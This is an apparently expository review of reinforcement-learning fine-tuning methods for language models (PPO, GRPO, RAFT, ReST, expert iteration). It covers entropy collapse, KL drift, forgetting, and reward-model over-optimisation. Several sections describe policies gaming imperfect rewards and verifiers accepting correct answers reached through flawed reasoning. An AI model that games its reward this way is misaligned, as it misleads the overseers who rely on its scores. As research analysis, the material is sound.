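Training against a reward makes a model's outputs less varied, partly by design, because the model learns to stop giving wrong answers. This becomes harmful when correct answers disappear too, because the trainer then has fewer solutions to learn from and a user who samples several answers gets little more than one distinct answer. In theory, PPO's KL penalty counteracts this loss of variety, while a rejection-sampling loop has no such protection unless the developer adds it. But the two methods have done about equally well in the closest thing to a direct test, and models trained with policy-gradient methods without the penalty can lose nearly all their entropy.

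### Measures of variety

Some measures of variety are based on wording. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, for each n from 1 to 5, and multiplies the five results. Two answers with no repeated words score 1, while two identical copies of one such answer score $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. Rephrasing the same algebra raises the score. The score can also stay high for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, if researchers calculate it from one answer to each of many prompts.

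Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a token that is certain has zero. Papers usually report the average per token, which can look misleadingly low. At an average of 0.018 nats, a 500-token answer has a total entropy of 9 nats, the same as a choice among about 8,000 equally likely texts. Many of those texts may give the same solution in slightly different words.

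Counting different correct solutions is a more relevant measure of variety for reasoning, but it needs a rule for when two solutions differ. Havrilla and colleagues sampled 96 answers to each training problem from two SFT models. The model trained for two epochs produced an average of 3.7 unique correct solutions per problem, compared with 2.9 for the model trained for four epochs.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% and the second 10%. With 96 attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores almost 100%. However, a model that writes the same correct solution to each problem every time has a perfect pass@k and no variety.

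### Losing a solution by chance

Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning can lose a good solution even when the reward never favours another solution over it. In an idealised example, suppose a prompt has two equally good solutions, A and B, and the policy starts by writing each half the time. Each round keeps four answers and refits the policy to match their proportions of A and B exactly.

Let $p$ be the probability of A. Two answers drawn from the policy differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which starts at 0.5. If a round keeps $m$ answers, the share of A among them is $p$ on average, with a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. That share becomes the new probability $p'$, so

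$$\mathbb{E}\big[2p'(1-p')\big] = 2p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big).$$

With four kept answers, the expected variety shrinks by a quarter each round.

| Answers kept per round | Expected variety after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.365 | 0.174 |
| 96 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.450 |

The chance that all four answers in the first round are the same solution is one in eight. If that happens, the other solution's probability falls to zero, and no later round can bring it back. Exact filtering preserves the relative odds of correct answers only with unlimited samples.

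In real training, a few epochs at a low learning rate move the policy only part of the way to the kept answers. If it moves a fifth of the way, the variety lost per round with four answers falls from 25% to 1%, because the loss depends on the square of the distance. Networks also generalise across prompts. If 1,024 prompts in a round all involved the same choice, such as an equation or a table, their chance imbalances would mostly cancel out. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a quick collapse in a run with large batches of new prompts, but a better one in a loop that keeps reusing a small dataset.

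GRPO avoids this loss because when all four answers are right, each has an advantage of zero, so a split of three As and one B doesn't push the model toward A. PPO nearly avoids it too if its critic correctly predicts success.

The KL penalty also pushes the policy back towards the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives solutions A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalised reward of B is higher than that of A by $0.05 \ln 4$, or about 0.07, provided both earn the same reward before the penalty. This push is weak but always towards the reference odds, whereas sampling noise averages out.

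### Why common solutions gain on rare ones

Chance affects A and B alike if they start out equally likely, but if one is more common, sampling favours it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect for the KL-penalised objective in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, assuming that the trainer rewards only the correct solutions found in a batch of samples. A common solution is more likely to appear in the batch and therefore to gain probability. They call this selection bias.

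The earlier policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.20, correct answer B 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.75. Eight samples contain A but not B 56% of the time, and B but not A only 7% of the time. If a batch contains A but not B and $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalised optimum raises A to 0.65 and lowers B to 0.02, so the odds of A over B rise from 4:1 to about 30:1. Fine-tuning that exactly fits the correct samples would lower B to zero. With the penalty, a later batch can still include B.

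Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which each correct solution gains probability in proportion to what it had before, provided the trainer knows every correct solution. The probabilities of all correct solutions therefore grow by the same factor, and their relative odds stay the same. Of the two effects, only selection bias makes rare solutions less likely relative to common ones.

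Bu and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated reasoning task, using the toy model from their theorem. The simulation has four layers with two states in each, and a valid path connects the correct start to the correct end. One valid path is easy, meaning the base model finds it often, and the other three are hard. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Easy valid paths, % of outputs | Hard valid paths, % of outputs | Hard paths as % of valid paths |
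|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7 | 8.1 | 27 |
| RAFT | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 91.8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 26 |
| Policy gradient that rejects easy cases | 49.6 | 17.4 | 26 |

With the KL penalty, the hard paths' share of valid paths barely changed, as the theory of the penalised optimum predicts. PPO without the penalty lost most of that share and did only slightly better than RAFT. But GRPO with the penalty produced 37% invalid outputs, compared with 2% to 3% for the three methods that collapsed. A weaker penalty would probably have produced fewer invalid outputs but kept less probability on the hard paths.

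### Do positive examples cause the collapse?

Experiments on real models suggest that training only on correct answers reduces entropy fastest. Xiong and colleagues tracked RAFT++ and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ on both models. After about 100 rounds, once its entropy had settled at a low level, RAFT++ improved more slowly, which let GRPO overtake it. The researchers attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration, because a low-entropy policy rarely samples new ways of reasoning.

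The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because learning may slow for other reasons, such as the model running out of easy improvements. Better evidence is that raising the upper clip limit in RAFT++ from 0.2 to 0.28 on the LLaMA model kept entropy steadier and gave better results late in training. The entropy comparison covers GRPO, not PPO, so it doesn't show whether PPO preserves more variety.

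To test the role of positive examples more directly, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the *DAPO* problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, then repeated the training twice, once with only the tokens that had non-negative advantages and once with only those that had non-positive advantages. The non-negative version resembles RAFT++, but it gives more weight to correct answers on hard problems and learns nothing from problems whose sampled answers are all correct.

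The table shows entropy at the end of training, along with average accuracy and pass@64 over five mathematics tests. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy, % | Pass@64, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
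| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| GRPO with upper clip limit of 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Training only on non-negative advantages gave the lowest entropy, and a pass@64 slightly below the untrained model's. But ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch lost almost as much entropy, so using wrong answers doesn't guarantee variety. GRPO's lead over the non-negative version in pass@64 (71.3% against 67.7%) is also weak evidence, because it comes entirely from seven more problems solved on the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. On the other three tests, the non-negative version was slightly ahead. GRPO with one update per batch is stronger evidence, since it beat the non-negative version on all five tests.

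Jin and colleagues' token-level explanation of the effect of positive advantages is incomplete. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the others, and they argue that common tokens keep gaining because they are sampled more often. But if every sampled token has the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.9 has its logit pushed by +0.1 nine times in ten and by −0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. The baseline argument likewise implies that training on correct answers alone has the same expected first step on a prompt as training on all answers. The large differences in entropy must therefore come from sampling noise, the weight of each prompt, clipping, or taking several steps on one batch.

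Clipping is plausibly part of the explanation because it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Raising the limit to 0.28 lets a rare token become ten times as likely in ten batches instead of thirteen. In the experiment without clipping, the final entropy was almost four times that of ordinary GRPO with four updates, which supports this explanation. But entropy still fell far below its starting value, so clipping can't be the only cause.

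Before training, the model usually gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, and adding a term to reduce entropy narrowed it further. Training that makes answers less varied may therefore also make the model's probabilities less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Pass@k after expert iteration and PPO

Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO that had a KL penalty of 0.05, and measured how many problems each model solved at least once in 96 attempts. The figures are percentages, and the PPO rows are from runs that used only the verifier's reward.

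| | GSM8K after SFT, 7B | GSM8K after SFT, 13B | GSM8K without SFT, 7B | GSM8K without SFT, 13B | SVAMP without SFT, 7B | SVAMP without SFT, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 84 | 22 | 27 | 30 | 36 |
| Expert iteration | 80 | 88 | 45 | 83 | 70 | 93 |
| PPO | 77 | 85 | 50 | 83 | 72 | 89 |

Expert iteration leads in three cases, PPO leads in two, and they tie in one. Neither method reduced pass@96 below its starting value. If the KL penalty gave PPO a large advantage in variety, that advantage should have appeared here.

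The gain over the SFT model comes partly from that model's long training. SFT for two epochs gave a pass@96 of 76%, and two more epochs lowered it to 72%. PPO starting from the two-epoch model reached 80%, the same as expert iteration. In the runs without SFT, much of the large increase may come from learning to format answers so that the grader accepts them.

Ninety-six attempts may also be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions. Gai and colleagues compared a GRPO-trained model with its base model at up to 8,192 attempts. The GRPO model led by 9.5 percentage points with one attempt and by 8.8 with 64, but by only 0.7 with 2,048. The base model led from 3,072 attempts on, and by 3.8 points at 8,192. Their GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, so such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained model can still do everything the base model could.

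Results at these very large values of k need some caution because the verifier checks only the final answer, so a model that guesses widely will eventually get some numbers right by luck. This may explain part of the base model's lead. The practical loss is also small for anyone who draws only a few dozen answers.

### Why the experiments disagree

On human-preference data, Dong and colleagues found that RAFT gave higher diversity scores than the SFT model at a sampling temperature of 1.0, but lower ones at 0.7. Repeated sampling below temperature 1 should reduce diversity, so the lower score at 0.7 is expected. The higher score at 1.0 is more surprising, because a policy that maximises reward alone always gives the single best answer. After ten to twelve rounds of partial fine-tuning, the model was evidently still far from that policy. RAFT's answers may also have gained a richer vocabulary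 without becoming more varied for any one prompt.

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that PPO can also reduce variety on human-preference tasks. Their study included best-of-N, but this method picks among samples at inference time without retraining the model, so it is a poor proxy for iterated fine-tuning, where any loss of variety can build up over rounds. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematics, PPO settled on one answer format while expert iteration shifted only slightly towards it, which is the reverse of the usual expectation.

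The number of rounds probably explains much of the contrast between the results of Havrilla et al. and Xiong et al. Havrilla et al. ran expert iteration for two to five rounds with 96 samples per problem, and the idealised calculation predicts almost no loss of variety by chance in that range. Xiong et al. ran RAFT++ for more than 100 rounds with four answers per prompt.

Restarting from the pretrained model also helps preserve variety. Expert iteration did this each round, so any narrowing could carry over only through the training data and couldn't build up in the weights. As Havrilla and colleagues define the method, each round's dataset also includes the solutions from earlier rounds, so a solution stays in the data even if the newest model no longer produces it. RAFT++ always continued from the current policy and discarded old answers. No experiment varied these choices one at a time,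 so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Limiting the loss

Removing duplicates is one of the easiest precautions. In the two-solution example, keeping one copy of each solution restores even odds whenever both appear among the four samples. This gives a 26% chance that both survive ten rounds and raises the expected variety after those rounds from 0.03 to 0.13. Havrilla and colleagues' SFT model wrote only about three unique correct solutions in 96 attempts, so removing duplicates changed the weights a great deal. Longer answers are rarely identical, so the filter would have to detect the same solution in different words.

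Capping the number of solutions per problem, as Singh and colleagues do at ten, balances easy and hard problems but doesn't favour rare solutions to the same problem. It can also slightly increase the variety lost by chance. If the model is refit exactly to the answers kept, keeping ten correct ones loses 10% of the variety per round, while keeping all 32 loses 3%. Keeping the ten most different solutions would avoid this.

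A higher sampling temperature finds more solutions but also more bad ones, which is why it made Zelikman and colleagues' models worse. Havrilla and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.0 for expert iteration as a compromise between getting varied outputs and avoiding degenerate text. There is a fairly good case for sampling at 1.0 instead of 0.7 when the starting model is strong, but less reason to go higher.

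Failed answers can help keep entropy up, as the run with only non-positive advantages showed, but that run was also less accurate than ordinary GRPO. Jin and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the weight of positive advantages during training, reducing it when entropy fell below 0.2 and increasing it when entropy rose above 0.2. This gave the best average accuracy of the entropy-control methods they tested, 45.7%, with a pass@64 of 73.2%. Taking only one update per batch gave a higher pass@64, 74.4%, but accuracy was 1.5 points lower. Another method, which limits updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage, reached a pass@64 of 75.8% with an accuracy of 45.0%.

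Training on a small set of similar problems can also reduce variety without lowering average accuracy. In the same setup, GRPO trained on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar ones was as accurate as GRPO trained on the full set of about 17,000. But its final entropy was 0.024 instead of 0.118, and its pass@64 was 69.6% instead of 74.4%.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, but its strength is hard to set. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the entropy collapse, but 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. More entropy also isn't always better, since raising the upper clip limit kept entropy high but cut accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 12.4% to 5.9%.

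Gai and colleagues found that the benefit of an entropy bonus depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. They added the bonus to GRPO on four tasks and measured the change in pass@8. The tasks included Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle, and Countdown, where the goal is to write an equation that reaches a target number using each given number once.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
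|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because when a task has only one or two solutions, spreading probability across more outputs mostly produces more wrong answers.

Their own method gives a correct answer a larger advantage if it was unlikely under the policy, and penalises unlikely wrong answers more than likely ones. With their Countdown settings, a correct answer that is ten times less likely than another gets an extra advantage of about 0.07. Across several models and mathematics tests, the method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. At 8,192 attempts, the model trained this way was still 1.6 points ahead of the base model, while ordinary GRPO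 had fallen 3.8 points behind it. A rejection-sampling loop could also give rarer correct answers more weight in fine-tuning, but it couldn't apply the penalty without training on wrong answers.

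## Does drift from the starting model build up over rounds?

Each round of a rejection-sampling loop, and each batch in PPO, starts from a policy that earlier training has changed. Researchers call the accumulated change "drift", but they use the word for several problems. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model can keep growing. The policy can over-optimise, so that its score on an imperfect reward rises while its answers get worse. It can also lose abilities that the training task doesn't use (forgetting).

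PPO's penalty directly affects only the KL divergence. It can't correct a faulty reward, and there is little evidence that it prevents over-optimisation any better than stopping training earlier.

### Growing KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked PPO runs without a KL penalty and found that the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For small changes, the square root of the KL behaves like a distance, so doubling the number of equal steps quadruples the KL if they all go in one direction, but only doubles it if their directions are unrelated. The quadratic growth suggests that successive PPO updates mostly push the policy in the same direction. Repeated best-of-K has no built-in limit on KL either, since each exact round after the first adds about $\log K$ nats.

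With a KL penalty at a fixed β, PPO has a fixed optimum, so the KL from the starting model should eventually level off. Dong and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty also limits RAFT's drift. They subtracted the penalty from the reward before ranking the eight answers to each prompt, and stopped each run at its best model.

| KL coefficient | Final reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
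| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 |

A larger KL coefficient kept the policy closer to the initial model but lowered the reward somewhat. Most of that drop had occurred by a coefficient of 0.01, and the further drop at 0.1 is small enough to be noise. Perplexity hardly changed, whereas in PPO a stronger penalty had clearly lowered it.

The penalty is weaker in RAFT because it can only change which answer is selected for fine-tuning. Suppose a policy has already drifted and samples two answers. Answer A has a reward of 2.4 and a log-ratio of 12, and answer B has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 10. The table treats each answer as one action and assumes that PPO's critic correctly predicts the average of the two penalised rewards.

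| β | Penalised rewards, A and B | PPO's advantages, A and B | RAFT trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40, 2.00 | 0.20, −0.20 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.20, 1.00 | 0.10, −0.10 | A |
| 0.19 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.01, −0.01 | A |
| 0.25 | −0.60, −0.50 | −0.05, 0.05 | B |

As β rises to 0.19, PPO's update shrinks to a twentieth of its original size, while RAFT's stays the same. At β = 0.25, RAFT switches to answer B and trains on it at full strength, even though B is already about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. RAFT could move back towards the reference model only by picking an answer with a lower log-ratio, which a policy that has drifted far rarely samples.

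In the 2025 mathematics experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that the KL from the initial policy rose faster in RAFT++ than in GRPO early in training. RAFT++ was also more accurate at that stage, so the faster rise may reflect faster learning. Comparing the two at equal accuracy would be more informative. Even then, KL is an imperfect measure of how much training has changed a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise the KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

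### Errors in the reward model

Suppose a reward model slightly overrates confident answers. In the first round, the filter keeps more of the confident answers, and the policy learns to sound confident. In the second round, nearly all the samples are confident, and the filter keeps the most confident of them. Each round adds to the error from the last and moves the policy further from the texts the reward model was trained on. PPO moves the policy in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

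Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. A fall in the true reward therefore needs another cause, and they mainly blame answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

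To measure the effect without paying for human judgments, they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The team then optimised against the smaller models, either with PPO or by taking the best of $n$ samples from an unchanged policy. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the true reward:

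$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at $d = a/(2b)$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models and more training data made $b$ smaller or otherwise improved the true reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

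The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. An idealised RAFT loop with $K = 8$ would reach 10 nats between its fifth and sixth rounds. Real rounds fit their data less exactly and change the policy's answers to other prompts, so the formula is at best a rough guide to RAFT.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of over-optimisation. The curves looked much more alike when the methods were compared by their score on the imperfect reward model, and PPO reached a higher peak in true reward. A KL of 10 nats can therefore be safe for one method and too far for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without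 a separate reward model, so the rise and fall in true reward isn't unique to PPO.

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with different KL penalty coefficients and found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. At a given KL, the penalty raised the imperfect reward model's score without a measurable gain in true reward, which widened the gap between the two. It helped by making the policy settle sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

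Even if the KL penalty only works like early stopping, it is useful because a developer may not know when to stop. But β has to suit the reward model. If β is too low, the policy drifts past the point where true reward peaks before it settles, and the penalty only delays the decline.

ReST shows the same problem in a rejection-sampling loop. Gulcehre and colleagues asked people to score translations from 0 to 6. All the ReST variants scored higher than the supervised model, but people gave higher scores after a single Grow step than after more, even though the learned reward kept rising. The team suspects that the reward model generalised worse as the policy moved away from the model that had produced the earlier data. Rewards were also nearing their maximum, which left little range to distinguish good translations from better ones. When the team took the best of 200 samples from a policy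 trained with three Improve steps, the result reached the maximum reward of 1 and outscored the human reference translations.

One ReST variant that used a KL term and a learned value function did well with human raters. Gulcehre and colleagues credit these two components with preventing overfitting to the reward model. This is some evidence for regularisation, but the variant changed the whole training loss, so the result can't isolate the effect of the KL term.

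### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier for mathematics doesn't become less accurate as the policy drifts, but it does accept some bad solutions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on GSM8K. They ran up to five rounds of expert iteration with a 70-billion-parameter model and sampled 96 solutions per problem. They kept every solution with the right final answer when starting from the pretrained model, and one such solution per problem, chosen at random, when starting from an SFT model.

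For testing, each model chose its answer by majority vote. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

| Training | Wrong final answers, % | Right answers with a wrong step, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Expert iteration from the SFT model | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Expert iteration from the pretrained model | 23.5 | 19.8 |

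One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. In an accepted solution, the model correctly multiplies six by two but explains that "there are 2 days in a day".

Expert iteration from the pretrained model got nearly as many final answers right as SFT on human-written solutions, but its rate of flawed explanations was much higher (19.8% versus 11.4%). Starting expert iteration from the SFT model mostly avoided this. The rate rose only to 12.1%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. These estimates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

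Flawed solutions that reach the correct answer carry over because the filter accepts them along with sound ones. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 8% through sound reasoning and 2% through a lucky error. After one exact round on the correct answers, 80% of the policy's solutions are sound and 20% are lucky. Both kinds are now ten times as common, so their ratio is unchanged. Later rounds keep the same proportions because everything the policy now writes passes the filter.

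A KL penalty doesn't distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones either. With β = 0.5, the penalised optimum produces sound solutions 36% of the time and lucky ones 9%. Lucky solutions are rarer under the penalty only because all correct answers are.

A learned reward model did better here. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict after each step whether the solution would reach the right final answer, then used it instead of the verifier to choose the training solutions. Starting from the pretrained model, this lowered the share of right answers with a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5% when the same kind of reward model also selected the test answers. The reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step was easier than working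 out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can be a more reliable way to get a high reward.

### More rounds on the same problems

Iterated fine-tuning can overfit to its training problems even when the reward is accurate. In the ReST-EM experiments, Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round. Later rounds added a little and also improved results on GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data. On APPS, further rounds lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval. The researchers suspect overfitting, since APPS had only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

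In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran longer loops on three open models. They first fine-tuned each model on the original dataset, then repeatedly drew 50 answers per problem and trained the latest model on the correct ones. The table shows accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and in the best later round.

| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 72.2 | 73.4 → 77.8 | 75.4 → 78.1 |
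| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 66.4 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 19.0 → 21.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. The researchers picked the best round by its test accuracy, which biases its reported score upward. The programming gains were again small, at three extra problems out of 500 for Mistral and LLaMA-3, and the training set had only 374 problems.

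Wu and colleagues call their main finding "self-improvement reversal". As accuracy on the trained task rose, the solutions became less varied and the models did worse on problems unlike the training data. They saw this with several kinds of training loop, including ones that learned from pairs of right and wrong answers, so training only on correct answers can't be the whole cause.

ReST-EM gave a more encouraging result. The model trained on MATH solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested, and neither it nor the model trained on APPS got much worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. ReST-EM may have done better because its PaLM 2 models were stronger than the open models, because it restarted from the base model each round, or because it ran for fewer rounds.

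The number of rounds is a poor measure of this kind of overfitting. Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT for more than 100 rounds, but each round used only 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000, so a hundred rounds would cover about 12% of them. ReST-EM uses every training problem in each round. A developer with few problems therefore has more reason to worry about overfitting in the fifth round than a developer with a large supply does in the hundredth.

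### Forgetting other tasks

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after SFT and after GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new-task performance and forgetting.

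With GRPO, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly the same as accuracy on the new one rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing ability on the old tasks, most sharply in mathematics. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A curve based on KL alone explained 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments and 96% in a much simpler test with images of handwritten digits. In the digit test, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different labellings were perfectly accurate. When the team used SFT to train the network on the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original network, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

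Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting. Forgetting depends on how far the training answers shift the model, and on-policy training shifts it less because the answers come from the model itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, it roughly matched that model in how much it learned and how much it forgot.

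This suggests that a rejection-sampling loop with a verifier belongs on the side of reinforcement learning. Let $\pi_c$ be the reference model restricted to correct answers, $p$ its original success rate, and $q$ any policy that gives only correct answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_c) + \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = \pi_c$, the distribution that one ideal round of filtering produces. Filtering for correctness therefore moves the model toward the always-correct policy with the smallest KL from the reference model. (The forgetting experiments measured KL with the two distributions in the opposite order, so this argument doesn't carry over exactly.) RAFT with a learned reward model lacks this property, because it keeps only the top-scoring answers and the distribution continues to narrow.

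Shenfeld and colleagues also provide some direct evidence. They tested 1-0 Reinforce, which trains on the model's own answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones. This is close to a rejection-sampling loop that samples again after every update. Like GRPO, it reached higher accuracy on the new task with a smaller KL shift than the offline methods. Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but they attributed this to learning from wrong answers. The 1-0 Reinforce result contradicts that explanation.

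Singh and colleagues warn that loops which sample in small batches and always continue from the current policy can move far from the pretrained model and lose the ability to generalise to other tasks. RAFT works this way. Its small batches make it more on-policy, which should reduce forgetting, but continuing from the current policy lets changes build up in the weights. Both effects could occur if forgetting is slight at first and becomes serious over a long run. Training models with RAFT and ReST-EM to the same accuracy on the new task and then testing them on unrelated benchmarks would show which effect is larger.

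GRPO without a KL penalty caused little forgetting in these experiments, so the penalty isn't essential for preserving old abilities. It may still help in long runs, because it limits KL divergence from the starting model, which was the best predictor of forgetting.

### How well do the safeguards work?

There is good evidence for restarting from the base model each round. Singh and colleagues got much better results outside the training task this way, with no real loss on the training task itself. But a restart can't remove errors in the training data, because the latest policy still generates the next round's solutions. If that policy has learned to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, the restarted model will learn to do the same. Uesato and colleagues discarded solutions from earlier rounds when they started from the pretrained model because many of those solutions contained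 wrong steps.

The effect of keeping original data in the mix is harder to judge, because Gulcehre and colleagues don't report what happens to ReST without the human translations. The German–English data had 100 sampled translations for each human one, so human text made up only about 1% of the data before filtering. The human translations also had to pass the same threshold as the samples, so a reward model that underrated good human work would remove the examples that should have corrected it. A fixed share of human data, exempt from the filter, would be a stronger anchor.

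A refreshed reward model addresses over-optimisation more directly. The developer collects new judgments of the current policy's answers and retrains the reward model before going on. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

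The gain over a single stage is $b\,d\log k$, so refreshing helps most when the policy moves far. The formula gives a peak reward four times as high with four stages as with one, which is hard to believe. It assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every stage, although a policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain. The team derived this result but did not test it.

Gulcehre and colleagues also proposed refreshing the reward model between Grow steps but left it for future work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues had already periodically retrained the reward model for a chat model on fresh human feedback, and they reported that this improved their models. Uesato and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in preliminary tests when they retrained the reward model during expert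 iteration from an SFT model. They ran only a few rounds on grade-school mathematics, so the first reward model may have remained accurate enough. Refreshing is more likely to help with chat, although there it also requires new human judgments.

Early stopping takes little compute, but it needs a measure that training isn't optimising, such as the human ratings of ReST's translations. When a verifier provides the reward, accuracy on new problems shows overfitting, but someone has to read a sample of the solutions to find flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

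Inspecting the kept answers worked for the emoji problem in the RAFT project, which was easy to see. Developers can also log and read PPO's rollouts, but a rejection-sampling loop has a natural pause for doing so. Inspection helps less when rounds are large or errors are subtle. A person can read a useful sample of RAFT's 2,048 kept answers, but ReST's 16 million translations need automatic checks. Even trained annotators disagreed widely over the steps in grade-school mathematics, so a quick look through the data is likely to miss many flawed solutions.
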